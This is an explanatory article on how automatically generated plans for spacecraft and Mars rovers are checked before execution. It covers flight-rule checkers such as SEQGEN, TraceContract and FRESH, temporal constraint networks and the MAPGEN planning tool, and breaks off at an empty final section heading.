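# Checking automatically generated plans before spacecraft and rovers execute them

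## How a machine-made plan reaches a spacecraft

A spacecraft far from Earth follows a plan because no operator can steer it moment by moment. The plan consists of activities, which are units of work such as a drive or an observation. Each activity has a duration, needs energy and other resources, and can run only when certain conditions hold. For decades people chose and timed these activities by hand. Software called a planner now does part of that work, and a planner that mainly places given activities in time is called a scheduler. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (2024), by Moffi, Chien and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Mars rovers, describes automated planning as using a model of actions, states and resources to produce plans that achieve an intent and respect the spacecraft's safety constraints and its limits on time, energy and data volume.

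Plan checking means establishing, before a spacecraft acts on a plan, that the plan will not damage the vehicle or waste its time. Engineers checked plans long before software could write them. Planning software changes the task because it can combine activities in ways that no engineer has thought through.

### Why the check has to come first

Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to NASA, and more than an hour to reach Saturn. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the average distance to Mars as about 140 million miles (225 million kilometres), which light covers in twelve and a half minutes. If a rover at that distance ran into trouble, an order to stop could not reach it for 25 minutes, even if an operator responded at once. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance, the rover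 that landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, covers about 93 metres an hour in its standard autonomous driving mode. At that rate, it would travel nearly 40 metres before the order arrived.

Operators do not attempt that kind of control anyway, because they have too few contacts. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the routine for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. A typical Martian day, or sol (about 24 hours and 40 minutes), has one morning window for the uplink, the transmission of commands or plans from Earth. In three to five later windows, the rover sends data to orbiters, which relay it to Earth. Some of that data arrives too late for the next planning shift, so if the team needs an activity's results for that shift, it schedules the activity before the last relay pass that can deliver them in time. On some days, the difference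 between local time on Mars and on Earth means that data from the end of the sol arrives late in the working day on Earth. Unless the team works through the night, it misses the next uplink and plans for the sol after. Until that plan arrives, the team allows the rover only activities that will not make the data used for planning out of date. A drive, for instance, would take the rover away from the rocks in its latest pictures. Before a weekend, one uplink covers several sols.

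A contact can also fail altogether. NASA's *Sol 1166* reports that a problem with the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, kept a weekend plan from reaching Curiosity. The rover spent the weekend mostly monitoring its environment. This did no harm, but if a faulty plan had already been on board, engineers could not have corrected it until after the weekend.

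Some mistakes are noticed only when it is too late to fix them. The orbiter Mars Global Surveyor last communicated with Earth on 2 November 2006. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* attributes the loss to battery failure after a complex series of events involving the onboard memory and commands from the ground. Within 11 hours of the last signal, the empty batteries had probably left the spacecraft unable to control its orientation. The events began with a mistake in a computer update five months earlier, in June. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, the staff had followed their standard procedures, which were insufficient to catch the error. The error did not come from an automated planner, but the case is relevant because people had checked the work and the error still remained on board for months before it led to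 the loss of the spacecraft.

### One sol, from goals to wheels

Planning for a rover's sol starts on Earth with a set of goals. On Curiosity, as Gaines and colleagues describe it, one group plans weeks or months ahead, and another uses those plans to write a look-ahead plan that typically covers a week. The daily team receives a skeleton of the sol based on the look-ahead plan, with the main objectives, a rough order of events around the communication windows, and guidelines for how much time, energy and data the sol may use. Perseverance's planning day starts similarly. Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* describes a team that meets to review the previous plan and the decisions ahead, and already knows whether the sol will involve coring, abrasion or imaging.

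Suppose the skeleton calls for a drive to an outcrop. The team breaks this goal into activities: heating the wheel motors, driving, and photographing the new surroundings. Other work has to fit around them. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) presents an example sol for Perseverance with science observations before the drive, images after it, and then a relay pass. Heaters run alongside these activities, and the computer sleeps in the gaps.

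The next step is to make a timed plan. To schedule the drive, a person or an automated planner needs to predict conditions at that hour, such as the temperature of the motors and the charge in the battery. A timeline is the predicted course of one such state or resource over the plan. The automated planner computes its timelines from a domain model, a formal description of the activities, states and resources and the constraints between them. Human planners know much of this from experience and some of it from flight rules, which are written restrictions on how a spacecraft is operated, meant to protect its health or its mission. Neither people nor software can predict exactly how long a drive will take. The Curiosity team therefore gives each block of activities a margin, which is time or another resource held in reserve against prediction errors, and adds a cleanup step in case the activities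 exceed the margin.

The rover cannot directly execute an activity such as "drive to the outcrop", so the team translates the activities into command sequences, which are ordered and usually timed lists of commands. In a scheme Perseverance inherited from Curiosity, a master sequence starts submaster sequences, which start the sequences for single activities, at times the team set on the ground. For a drive, the team also supplies waypoints, where the rover begins new instructions, and keep-out zones, which it must not enter. The team then verifies and reviews the whole package, and a mission controller called the Ace sends it to Mars.

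This checking goes on even when nobody has changed a command. The sequences for Curiosity's first weeks had been tested in detail and were on the spacecraft well before landing. In *Sol 1 Update on Curiosity from USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff*, Herkenhoff still expected the planning shifts to mainly involve modelling the planned activities again.

On board, a program called the executive starts, monitors and ends the activities. It may simply run a list by the clock, or it may be more elaborate and react to events. Beneath it, ordinary flight software turns each command into signals for motors, heaters and cameras, and also makes some decisions itself. In Perseverance's standard driving mode, this software maps the ground ahead from stereo images and steers around keep-out zones and any hazards it detects. According to figures from Maimone and colleagues, the rover had driven about three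 quarters of its total distance in this mode by 11 December 2025. Reviewers on Earth see the waypoints and keep-out zones for such a drive, but not the exact path the wheels will take.

### Plans made on the ground and plans made on board

When a planner runs on Earth, people can read its output before uplink, check it with other software, and discard it if necessary. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, ran on Earth when they generated waypoints for Perseverance in December 2025. Reviewers have hours to check a plan. Moffi and colleagues report an average of six and a half hours for the rover's daily planning.

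When the planner is on board, nobody reads the plan before the spacecraft starts to execute it. By the time the plan appears in the data sent to Earth, the spacecraft may have finished it. Missions accept this because the spacecraft has more current information than its operators. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues' *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* explains that operators do not know the exact conditions on the spacecraft, so they give it goals for a period and leave the timing to the software. JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent* also makes the economic argument that a spacecraft that communicates with Earth less often leaves the Deep Space Network free to serve others. Perseverance has used an onboard scheduler of this kind since October 2023.

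Such checks began with the Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built and tested on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. The probe was then more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe three main components: a planner, an executive, and a diagnosis program named Livingstone. The operators supplied two goals, an hour of orbit determination every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. In the planner's model, determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids, and taking pictures required the camera to point at them. If the spacecraft pointed elsewhere, the planner added a turn. The executive broke the resulting task into single snapshots and checked that the camera stayed on. Livingstone compared sensor readings with its model's predictions, inferred which part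 had failed, and recommended a repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new one, which took the planner 50 to 90 minutes to generate.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the software controlled the probe for 29 hours starting on 17 May and for six hours on 21 May, and handled four simulated failures. A deadlock in the executive cut the first run short, but the two runs together met every objective.

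The Remote Agent experiment changed how engineers used flight rules. Bernard and colleagues explain that engineers could previously use these rules to check a sequence but not to generate one. In the Remote Agent, a rule such as "take no pictures while the engine is thrusting" became part of the model from which the planner built its plans. The engineers needed a reason to trust plans that they would not read before the spacecraft executed them, so they made a method for developing and testing such software one of the experiment's objectives.

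Planning can move on board in stages. The Remote Agent could run a traditional command sequence, execute a complete plan from the ground, fill in a partly finished plan, or build a whole plan from goals. The team meant to build confidence with a 12-hour run on a ground-made plan, then let the onboard planner take over. A spacecraft fault on 6 May used up the time for the 12-hour run, so the project went straight to onboard planning. Nayak and colleagues take this decision as strong evidence of the project's confidence. Confidence was surely part of the reason, but only one week remained for the experiment, and the longer run with onboard planning was more important.

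Bernard and colleagues maintain that the Remote Agent's autonomy did not differ in kind from that of ordinary fault protection, the onboard software that responds to failures. They argue that both command the spacecraft based on its current state, and that engineers can test both and predict their behavior within limits. Nayak and colleagues, from the same team, write that people worried because the Remote Agent could compose new, untested sequences in unexpected situations. The comparison with fault protection is fair about what triggers the software but weaker about its output, since fault protection usually draws on responses that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. With a planner on board, people have to examine the planner and its model instead of the plan, or supply a second program to check each plan.

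### Four ways for a drive to go wrong

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it does what the mission needs. If the specification sets a minimum motor temperature for a drive, a program can verify that the drive starts only after the predicted temperature has reached that minimum. The plan could still be a bad one if the minimum is wrong or the drive won't take the rover to an outcrop useful to the geologists, and checking for those problems is part of validation.

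A plan for driving a rover up a sandy slope might be to heat the wheel motors, drive for two and a half hours around two keep-out zones, photograph the new position, and send the pictures through an orbiter. A bug in the planner could make this plan break a constraint in the model, for example by starting the drive while the predicted motor temperature is still too low, or by scheduling the photographs after the relay pass that should carry them. The plan and the model contain everything needed to find this error, so a second program can find it without knowing anything more about Mars. Flight-rule checkers do this once the plan exists, and constraint networks can keep the planner from making the error.

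A drive that satisfies every constraint can still harm the rover if the model is wrong or incomplete. JPL designed Perseverance to travel up to 20 kilometres and later requalified it for 100. During the requalification, Maimone and colleagues report, engineers discovered that the rover was using its wheel-drive and steering brakes much more than they had modelled, and they changed how they start a sol's first drive to reduce the wear. A checker that uses the same model as the planner repeats the model's mistakes. Engineers can search the model for contradictions and missing constraints, but they need hardware tests or flight data to show that one of its numbers is wrong.

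The executive may depart from the plan even when the plan is sound and the model is accurate. It might start the drive before the heating is finished, or never send the command that ends it. The Remote Agent's deadlock was a failure of this kind, and left the ion engine running when the plan required it to stop. But a flexible plan lets some actions start at any time within set bounds, so an early or late start can still follow the plan. For example, the executive may start the drive early because the motors warmed up quickly.

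A plan can also fail when the executive runs it correctly but conditions on the ground differ from the prediction. In September and October 2024, Perseverance began its climb out of Jezero Crater on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The route planners had expected an easy climb because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like ground that both rovers had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that it was "far less cohesive than anticipated", and numerous drives ended in faults even after the team had raised the limits on wheel slip. The rover reached the top by the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand, after some driving across the slope and backwards. Checking those plans against the expected terrain would not have revealed the problem, but the rover's software applied the slip limits during the drives and stopped the wheels.

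One could also describe that hill as a case of a wrong soil model. The distinction between a wrong model and uncertainty depends on what engineers can know before the drive. They can measure how often the brakes engage and correct the figure for every later plan, but they can't be sure how well the wheels will grip the next slope until the rover is on it. A plan can allow for that uncertainty through margin, limits that the software enforces during the drive, or simulation over a range of possible ground.

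## Checking command sequences against flight rules

Many flight rules come from faults that engineers found during development and did not fully fix before launch. Others, according to JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation for a rule checker, cover design oddities that the project accepted, failure modes found in testing, or ways of operating that would waste time. A mission can have hundreds or thousands of rules, too many for operators to check by hand while they plan a day's commands, so they leave as much of the checking as they can to software.

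This check is still needed when the spacecraft has fault protection. *Command Errors* lists mistakes that fault protection cannot catch, including wrong inputs to a manoeuvre, wrong times for an observation, and failure to set a parameter introduced by new flight software. A sequence with such a mistake may consist entirely of valid commands, which the spacecraft will carry out.

### How engineers word the rules

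System engineers usually keep flight rules in a spreadsheet or database. *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT* (Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the entry for a radio amplifier. Operators must turn it on 300 seconds before the transmitter, because it needs that long to warm up. The entry assigns the rule to the communications system and to every phase of the mission. It also grades the severity of a violation, which could lose data needed for full mission success but not for the minimum goals. Both the operators' procedures and the ground software enforce this rule, and the study notes that projects sometimes duplicate a check on purpose. Other rules become checks in the spacecraft's own software, or alarm limits on telemetry, the measurements the spacecraft sends back.

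In JPL's experience, nearly every flight rule at least partly fits one of three patterns: it forbids a command under some condition, forbids certain arguments to the command under that condition, or forbids the command within a set number of seconds of another. A program can easily read commands, arguments and times from a sequence file, but the condition may depend on facts that the file does not contain.

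The table gives examples of what a program needs to check different kinds of rule. Most come from Barringer and colleagues, who drew largely on three NASA lunar missions. The power limit follows an example in *SEQ_GEN*, a 1990s paper by Salcedo and Starbird about JPL's software for building command sequences.

| Kind of rule | Example | What a program needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering and timing | Turn on the amplifier 300 seconds before the transmitter | The commands and their times |
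| State | Do not fire the main thrusters in the mode for precise pointing | The mode at the start and every command that changes it |
| Measured condition | Do not power on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C | A temperature reading or a prediction |
| Resource limit | Keep power use within a set range | A model of how commands change power use |
| Pointing | Never point an instrument at the Sun | The predicted orientation of the spacecraft and the direction of the Sun |

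Barringer and colleagues suggest leaving the Sun rule to a simulator. Their program for the temperature rule gets temperature readings from the spacecraft's status reports. This works when checking a log or during operations, but before uplink the readings for the coming day do not exist. The checker therefore needs predicted temperatures, or a person has to judge whether the instrument will be warm enough.

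### Predicting the state of the spacecraft

SEQGEN, the program that Salcedo and Starbird describe, developed from software for the Mars orbiter of the Mariner Mars 1971 project. Voyager, Galileo and other projects wrote their own versions before JPL built one that any mission could adapt. A project supplies files that define its commands, activities, models and rules. The user then requests activities, and SEQGEN expands each one into timed commands. The user's choices can affect which commands an activity includes, for example whether a manoeuvre turns on the gyroscopes.

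SEQGEN next uses discrete-event simulation to predict what the commands will do. It processes the commands in time order and updates the predicted state of the spacecraft after each one. For example, a command to turn on a heater might set the heater's state to "on" and increase the total power use. A command's effect can depend on the state before the command and can occur later. Events outside the spacecraft, such as contact periods with the Deep Space Network, can change the state in the same way.

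SEQGEN tests the rules as the state changes. Each rule contains a condition on the state variables, and the rule's type determines when that condition counts as a violation. There are eight built-in types, including ones for a condition that becomes true at all, stays true for too long, or becomes true too often. If none fits, the project can write the test into its models. SEQGEN displays violations above a timeline of the requested activities. When the user edits the sequence, SEQGEN immediately recalculates the states and tests the rules again.

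These results depend on which models the project has supplied. Without a model of power use, SEQGEN cannot detect that two instruments together draw too much power. With no models, it produces only a list of commands in time order.

SEQGEN writes both the sequence for the spacecraft and a predicted events file, which lists the commands, state changes and rule violations. Engineers can run further programs on this file. For GRAIL, NASA's mission to map the Moon's gravity, a script ran dozens of checks on it, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. The checks covered the content and order of the commands, flight-rule violations, and whether the modelling was consistent at its boundaries.

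The Activity Plan Generator (APGEN) works at an earlier stage, placing activities on a timeline, and can expand and schedule them automatically. JPL's Autogen software runs APGEN and SEQGEN together to produce commands for Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and other spacecraft. Tech Briefs reports that Autogen cut the time to generate a sequence from weeks to minutes.

### A heater rule as a state machine

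Suppose a rover's motor may move only after its heater has been on for 15 minutes. Engineers can check this rule with a monitor, a small program that reads the commands in order and reports violations. The monitor needs two states: Off, and On(*t*), where *t* is the time the heater came on.

- In Off, a heater-on command at time *t* leads to On(*t*). A move command is a violation.
- In On(*t*), a heater-off command leads back to Off. A move command at time *u* is a violation if *u* − *t* is less than 15 minutes. Another heater-on command changes nothing, because the heater is already running.

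After a violation, the monitor stays in the same state and continues with the next command. The heater is off at the start of the following sequence.

| Time | Command | State afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Heater on | On(09:00) | |
| 09:16 | Move motor | On(09:00) | Allowed: 16 minutes of heating |
| 09:20 | Heater off | Off | |
| 09:30 | Heater on | On(09:30) | |
| 09:41 | Move motor | On(09:30) | Violation: 11 minutes of heating |
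| 09:50 | Heater off | Off | |

A cruder program might look only for a heater-on command at least 15 minutes before each move. It would find the one at 09:00 and pass the sequence, although the motor had been cooling for ten minutes in between. The operators could repair the sequence by delaying the second move to 09:45. They would then have to recheck every other rule, because the new time might break one.

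Barringer and colleagues' monitor for the radio amplifier has the same two states, but its code depends on details that the one-line rule doesn't make clear. The monitor reports an error if the transmitter comes on exactly 300 seconds after the amplifier, although the wording of the rule seems to allow this. It also assumes that the amplifier is off when the sequence begins. If the previous day's commands had left the amplifier on and warm, the first command to turn on the transmitter would cause a false alarm.

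### The checker that flew with LADEE

That study led NASA to use the same method for the Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE), which launched on 7 September 2013 and ended its mission with a planned crash into the Moon on 18 April 2014. NASA's Ames Research Center sent the spacecraft command sequences daily. Each sequence had tens to hundreds of commands at fixed times, with no loops or branches, so reading the list once from top to bottom covered everything the sequence could do. Engineers could therefore check it with TraceContract, a library for the programming language Scala designed to analyse the logs of running software.

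*A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes the tool as the mission used it. Before a run, an operator selected the rules to check and entered the spacecraft's expected state. A monitor could then start from that state and avoid false alarms like the one a warm amplifier would cause.

Kurklu translated the rules from English into monitors by hand. She programmed 37, and the mission actively used 31. Some were simple, such as a limit on the number of commands per second. Another required a calculation on the arguments of certain commands. One rule stated that after a device receives power, its activation command must follow within a set interval, neither too early nor too late. The monitor for this rule looks up the activation command in a hand-compiled table of devices. A monitor that only reacted to commands as they appeared would not detect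 a missing activation command, so this one enters a TraceContract hot state, which it must leave before the sequence ends. If it is still in that state after the last command, TraceContract reports an error.

Kurklu and Havelund report that the biggest challenges were finding workable programming patterns and identifying which command parameters the English rules referred to, rather than writing correct Scala.

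The person responsible for command sequencing and verification recalled that the checker found errors often, "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". If a cycle meant one daily upload, that would be roughly a hundred faulty sequences over the mission. But this is one person's estimate, and the paper does not report how serious the errors were or how many alarms were false. It does report that nobody found a bug in TraceContract itself. Speed was not a concern with such short sequences. The paper gives no timings for the LADEE checker, but its successor, Daut, processed a log of 218 million events at 100,000 to 400,000 events per second, depending on the rule.

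### False alarms, missed violations and waivers

A checker can contain mistakes. Past missions used MATLAB for this work, and Barringer and colleagues print a MATLAB program for the thruster rule whose loop stops before the last entry in the log, so it would not examine a thruster firing recorded there. One of Kurklu and Havelund's listings looks for a command named "dispable x" instead of "disable x". The listings use made-up command names, so the flown code may not have contained this mistake. A monitor that did contain it would not find the command or raise the alarm. Engineers can catch both kinds of mistake by running the checker on sequences written to break each rule.

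FRESH reads the commands but does not simulate the spacecraft, so it leaves some rules for people to check. If a command does not appear in the day's load, FRESH can clear any rule that restricts only that command. If the command does appear and the rule depends on a condition that FRESH cannot determine, a person has to decide. JPL writes that FRESH often reduces a list of thousands of rules to between 20 and 50. Operators can settle many of these quickly because they know, for example, whether the spacecraft is in safe mode. Some of the flagged rules will turn out not to apply. These false alarms are deliberate, but people who have dismissed the same alarm for weeks may dismiss it on the day it is correct.

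FRESH can also miss violations of timing rules. It checks timing within only one sequence at a time, so it may not flag two commands that come too close together in parallel sequences. This matters for a rover like Perseverance, whose master sequence starts many others. JPL advises projects that use parallel sequences to apply timing rules with care or not at all, and offers separate simulation software for complex timing. JPL lists Perseverance's mission only as a prototype user of FRESH, along with the Jupiter probe Europa Clipper and the Earth-observing radar satellite NISAR.

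A waiver is a documented permission to break a rule for a good reason, usually on a particular occasion. For example, if a motor's heater failed, engineers might decide that the motor could safely move without it on a warm afternoon. With the LADEE checker, an operator could leave the heater rule out of that run, but this would also hide any other violation of the rule in the same sequence. An exception for one command at one time would be safer. With SEQGEN, the user decides whether to accept a violation. Salcedo and Starbird describe a cycle of editing and checking that ends when the user is satisfied with the sequence, and they do not describe SEQGEN blocking a sequence that still breaks a rule.

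Rules can also contradict one another. If a second rule forbade running the heater for more than ten minutes at a time, no sequence in which the motor moves could satisfy both. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), whose examples include a robot that helps people dress, presents a way to find such conflicts. A program searches for a sequence of events that respects every rule and meets given conditions. To find the heater conflict, engineers would have to require the sequence to include a move, because an empty sequence breaks neither rule.

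This kind of search is easier to automate when engineers write the rules in a restricted notation. Kurklu and Havelund acknowledge that rules in a full programming language like Scala are hard to analyse. Their checker would report a violation in every sequence that moved the motor, and the engineers would have to work out for themselves that the rules were at fault.

### From English to code

Engineers have long looked for ways to turn written rules into software with less work. *Spacecraft command verification* describes an early checker for the aerospace company TRW. The company expected a conventional program to take 36 person-months, but developers built and tested the checker in three months using rule-based artificial intelligence. The saving is uncertain because the first figure is an estimate of labour and the second is actual calendar time. At JPL, Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues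 (1994) designed a system in which operations staff could write the rules and models themselves.

Recent work uses language models for the translation. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) uses them to translate 79 requirements from one module of a production system into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. A separate tool can then use the output to check records of the system's behaviour. The method also tries to match different names for the same item, a problem similar to the one Kurklu had with command parameters. According to the paper, a complete system often has more than 1,000 requirements and very large documents that describe its interfaces. These requirements specify how a system behaves, whereas flight rules restrict how people operate it, but both must be translated from English into a form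 that a program can test.

Changes in wording can make this kind of translation less reliable. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) turns operators' instructions for a spacecraft rendezvous into formal specifications. With a hand-written parser, the system produced trajectories that met the intended specification in 87% of cases when the phrasing was familiar, but in only 60% when the instructions followed the style of radio communication. With the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, its results on all three sets of instructions were close to those from a correct specification. That is encouraging for flight rules, which many engineers write in their own words. But the system only had to produce one suitable trajectory, whereas a flight-rule monitor has to give the right answer for every sequence it checks. If a model writes "after" where the rule requires "before", the monitor will still run, so engineers need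 to test each translated rule on sequences that obey it and sequences that break it.

### The loss of Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars and its moon Phobos on 7 July 1988. At the end of August, ground controllers sent the probe a faulty command, which people had written without an automated planner. Roald Sagdeev, who led the institute responsible for the probe, told the weekly *Moscow News* that someone had accidentally left out a single character (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988).

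The cognitive scientist Donald Norman quotes an explanation from the journal *Science* that the omission changed the meaning of the code so that it started a test sequence. Engineers had stored this sequence in the probe's permanent memory for use before launch. The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)* reports that the probe's attitude control shut down, the solar panels no longer faced the Sun, and the batteries ran out. Controllers discovered the error only when they heard nothing in a scheduled session on 2 September. They tried to regain contact until 3 November.

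According to one account, the computer that was supposed to check all commands before transmission was out of order, and a technician broke procedure by sending the command without waiting for the repair. The Space Review does not mention this computer and points to a lack of safeguards in the probe's own operating system. Both explanations may be true. Norman blames the design of a command language in which such a small slip could have such serious consequences, and rejects the "malignant bad luck" to which *Science* attributed the loss.

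A checker that compared the command with a list of valid ones might have rejected it as malformed. If the remaining characters formed a different valid command, the checker would have needed a rule against starting ground tests in flight. It would also have needed to examine the command in the form the probe would receive. SEQGEN, for example, writes out readable command names and leaves the conversion to binary to other software, so it cannot find errors introduced by that conversion. If the account of the broken computer is correct, the ground system also needed a way to block transmission until the check was complete.

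## Enforcing constraints while a plan is being built

A flight-rule checker reports a violation only after it is in the plan, and it must run again after each repair. A planning tool can instead apply the constraints during editing, and block or adjust any change that would break one. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that a rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. An ordinary editor lets the user move the picture to 11:00 and then displays a warning. With active enforcement, the picture stops at 10:30 even if the user tries to drag it later.

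A time window for a single activity is easy to enforce. Enforcement is harder when activities depend on one another, because moving one can leave no valid time for another that is linked to it only through a chain of others. After every edit, the tool has to check whether any schedule still satisfies all the constraints.

### How a tool can tell that no schedule exists

Planners often enforce timing constraints with a simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl defined in *Temporal constraint networks* (1991). The network consists of time points, such as the start or end of an activity, and constraints between them. Each constraint sets a minimum and a maximum separation between two time points *x* and *y*, written *a* ≤ *y* − *x* ≤ *b*. One time point represents the start of the plan, so clock times can be expressed as separations from it. If the plan starts at 10:00, "the drive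 starts by 11:30" means that the drive starts at most 90 minutes after the plan does. *Recent Advances in Temporal Networks* (Hunsberger, 2023) lists release times, deadlines, orderings and durations among the constraints such a network can express.

To test the network, Dechter and colleagues split each constraint into two upper limits, *y* − *x* ≤ *b* and *x* − *y* ≤ −*a*. They draw these as a distance graph, in which a limit *y* − *x* ≤ *w* becomes an arrow from *x* to *y* with weight *w*. The limits along a path of arrows add up. If *y* comes at most 60 minutes after *x*, and *z* at most 20 minutes after *y*, then *z* comes at most 80 minutes after *x*. A path that returns to its starting point is a cycle, and adding the limits around it gives *x* − *x* ≤ total. The left side is zero, so no schedule exists if the total is negative.

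Conversely, if the graph has no negative cycle, some set of times satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the plan has a latest end, so that a path leads from its start to every time point. Each time point then has a shortest path from the start, and the length of that path can serve as its time. For any arrow from *x* to *y* with weight *w*, the shortest path to *y* cannot be longer than the shortest path to *x* followed by the arrow, so *y* − *x* ≤ *w*. These times therefore satisfy every constraint, and they are the latest possible. The lengths of the shortest paths back to the start, with their signs reversed, give the earliest times.

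Suppose a rover wakes at 10:00. It has to heat its wheel motors for 40 minutes, drive for 150 minutes and take pictures for 30 minutes, and it must finish the pictures by 14:30, when a relay pass begins. To save energy, the drive must start within an hour of when heating starts. Let *s* be the start of the plan at 10:00, and let *h*, *d* and *p* be the start times of heating, driving and photography.

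| Constraint | Limit in minutes | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Heating starts at 10:00 or later | *s* − *h* ≤ 0 | *h* → *s*, weight 0 |
| The drive starts at least 40 minutes after heating starts | *h* − *d* ≤ −40 | *d* → *h*, weight −40 |
| The drive starts at most 60 minutes after heating starts | *d* − *h* ≤ 60 | *h* → *d*, weight 60 |
| Photography starts at least 150 minutes after the drive starts | *d* − *p* ≤ −150 | *p* → *d*, weight −150 |
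| Photography starts by 14:00 | *p* − *s* ≤ 240 | *s* → *p*, weight 240 |

This graph has two cycles. The short one, between *h* and *d*, totals 60 − 40 = 20. The long one runs from *s* through *p*, *d* and *h* back to *s*, and totals 240 − 150 − 40 + 0 = 50. Neither total is negative, so a schedule exists. The heating can start between 10:00 and 10:50, the drive between 10:40 and 11:30, and the photography between 13:10 and 14:00.

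Now a thermal engineer asks the team not to start heating before 11:00, when the motors will be warmer. The weight of the arrow from *h* to *s* becomes −60, and the weights on the long cycle add up to 240 − 150 − 40 − 60 = −10. No schedule exists, because the plan is ten minutes too long. The request concerns only the heating, but it conflicts with a relay pass three and a half hours later. The team can resolve the conflict by relaxing any constraint on the cycle by ten minutes, for example by starting the heating at 10:50 or shortening the drive. Raising the 60-minute limit would not help, because its arrow is not on that cycle.

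The calculation is fast enough to repeat during editing. According to a tutorial by Hunsberger (2004), a standard algorithm finds all the shortest paths in time proportional to the cube of the number of time points. Once the tool has those paths, it can test a new constraint with one addition. In the example, the shortest path from *s* to *h* is 50, the new arrow back is −60, and the sum is −10.

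Some rules do not fit into such a network. If the arm must not move during a drive, it has to move either before or after the drive, and a single minimum and maximum cannot express that choice. A planner has to choose an order, add it as an ordinary constraint, and try the other order if the first leads to a negative cycle. Ten such pairs of activities can be ordered in up to 1,024 ways. Energy limits do not fit either, because the battery's charge depends on everything the rover has done since it last charged.

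### MAPGEN and its operators

NASA first used this kind of enforcement to plan a rover's sols on Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the work. The operations team had 19.5 hours to plan each sol for both rovers. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner used the program MAPGEN to turn these requests into a plan.

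MAPGEN joined two existing programs, APGEN and EUROPA. Operators saw and edited the plan in APGEN, JPL's activity planner, which gave each activity a fixed time and could not represent constraints between activities. EUROPA, a constraint engine from NASA's Ames Research Center, held the same plan as a network of time points. Some of its constraints came from the domain model, such as the requirement that the computer stay on during a drive. Others applied for only one sol, such as a requirement that a drive to a certain rock end before 13:30, and users typed these into a separate program, the Constraint Editor. The planner added more whenever it chose an order for two activities that must not overlap.

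EUROPA enforced all these constraints continuously, but APGEN handled resources. It calculated resource use by simulating the plan forward, and could flag a violation but not determine how to repair it. Ai-Chang and colleagues do list automated repair of resource violations among MAPGEN's search techniques, but Bresina and colleagues do not describe how it worked.

Because EUROPA left the start times open within their bounds, MAPGEN could calculate how far the user could move an activity. In the earlier example, the user could drag the drive anywhere between 10:40 and 11:30, and MAPGEN would shift the heating and the pictures if necessary. If the user dragged one activity towards another that it must not overlap, MAPGEN pushed the second along and kept the two in the same order. To swap them, the user needed a "super-move", which suspended the planner's chosen ordering until the drag ended.

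When an edit could have many valid results, MAPGEN chose the one closest to the user's previous plan. It kept the current times as a reference schedule and minimised departures from them. The reference schedule did not have to be valid, so an operator could sketch a rough plan and let the software turn it into one that obeyed the constraints.

Operators could also ask MAPGEN to plan everything, to fit selected requests into the existing plan, or to place one activity near a chosen time. They rarely asked it to plan everything. The resulting plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but they had no intuitive structure, and the Tactical Activity Planner had to explain and defend the plan at an approval meeting. These plans also did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators instead added a few requests at a time and examined the plan as it grew, which gave them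 a complete plan at almost any moment.

MAPGEN limited its search so that operators wouldn't have to wait. It rejected an activity if placing it took more effort than its priority justified. Unlike a negative cycle, which proves that no schedule exists, a rejection didn't prove that the activity couldn't fit.

The evidence that MAPGEN helped is favourable but limited. Ai-Chang and colleagues write that engineers built more complex plans, with more science, in less time than they otherwise could have. SpaceNews reports that the tool could handle details that would otherwise occupy many people for many hours. But both rovers used MAPGEN, so the mission had no rover with hand-made plans for comparison.

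Bresina and colleagues consider the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of constraints that contradicted one another. For the drive example, the list would have four entries, one for each arrow on the negative cycle, but on the rovers it could have hundreds. One cause was that MAPGEN applied a new activity's constraints to a plan it had built without them. The new constraints often clashed with orderings it had chosen earlier, sometimes between small steps inside other activities. Operators found the lists useful while editing constraints, but during planning only the developers read them, to debug the software. Grouping related constraints typically shortened a list by a factor of ten, but someone short of time could still have tens of entries to read.

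The operators also had no good way to express preferences. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging the plan. MAPGEN did not allow this because EUROPA could not calculate the permitted ranges in a plan that contained a violation. The team designed a way to switch rules off and on again, but never had a chance to build it.

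### Copilot and Crosscheck

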